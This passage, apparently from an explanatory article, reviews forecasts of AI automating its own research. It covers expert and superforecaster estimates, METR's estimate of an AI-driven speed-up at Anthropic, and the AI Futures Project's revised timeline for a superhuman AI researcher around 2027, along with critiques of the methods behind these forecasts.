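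The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When asked to assume that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the superforecasters raised their estimate to 18%, while the experts stayed at about 20%. If a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought the acceleration would be more likely than not. Neither group expected physical compute to grow much faster, and both thought improvements after pre-training were the most likely to accelerate. The sample was small, and only one of the experts had a doctorate in computer science.

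The two years would have to begin by the end of 2026. If Anthropic's progress from October 2025 to October 2026 counts as twice the old pace, the following year would have to be four times the old pace for the two to average three times. But METR compared Anthropic's progress with the company's own record since March 2024, and Epoch AI's results suggest that progress had already sped up during that period. If the pace was then 1.5 times the 2018 to 2024 average, doubling it would already make it three times that average, and progress would only have to continue at that rate. The comparison is rough, because a benchmark index is not effective compute and Anthropic is only one company. Even so, 8% now looks too low, and 20% may be too.

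The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts the loop with a more detailed model. *AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario in which AI research largely automates itself in 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate, as above, that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is five months ahead of the scenario. The result surprised them because, less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up that large by November 2026 less than a 4% chance.

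They now forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, though their methods give a range of dates. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform the best experts at virtually every task before 2028.

| Method | Expected date |
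|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the gain in research speed per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

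The dates agree fairly well, but the methods are not independent, since several use data from the same company and the last starts from METR's estimate. The full model also gives the earliest date for a questionable reason. Its forecast uses only the runs that match a result to which the model had assigned a very low probability. AI improves unusually fast in these few runs, and in most of them it continues to do so. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later. They could not establish why the model had been wrong, so the remaining runs may be right about November for the wrong reasons.

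Much of the change in the forecast also depends on a number that METR considered highly uncertain. If Anthropic's pace has risen only 1.3-fold and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has sped up progress by a factor of a little over 1.2. That would have surprised few people. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

Most of these methods forecast only when AI will be able to take over the research, although the title of their post announces an intelligence explosion in 2027. Progress after that depends on the returns to research and on how much compute the experiments need. Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain acceleration. A superhuman AI researcher could therefore arrive in 2027 and be followed by very fast but steady progress.
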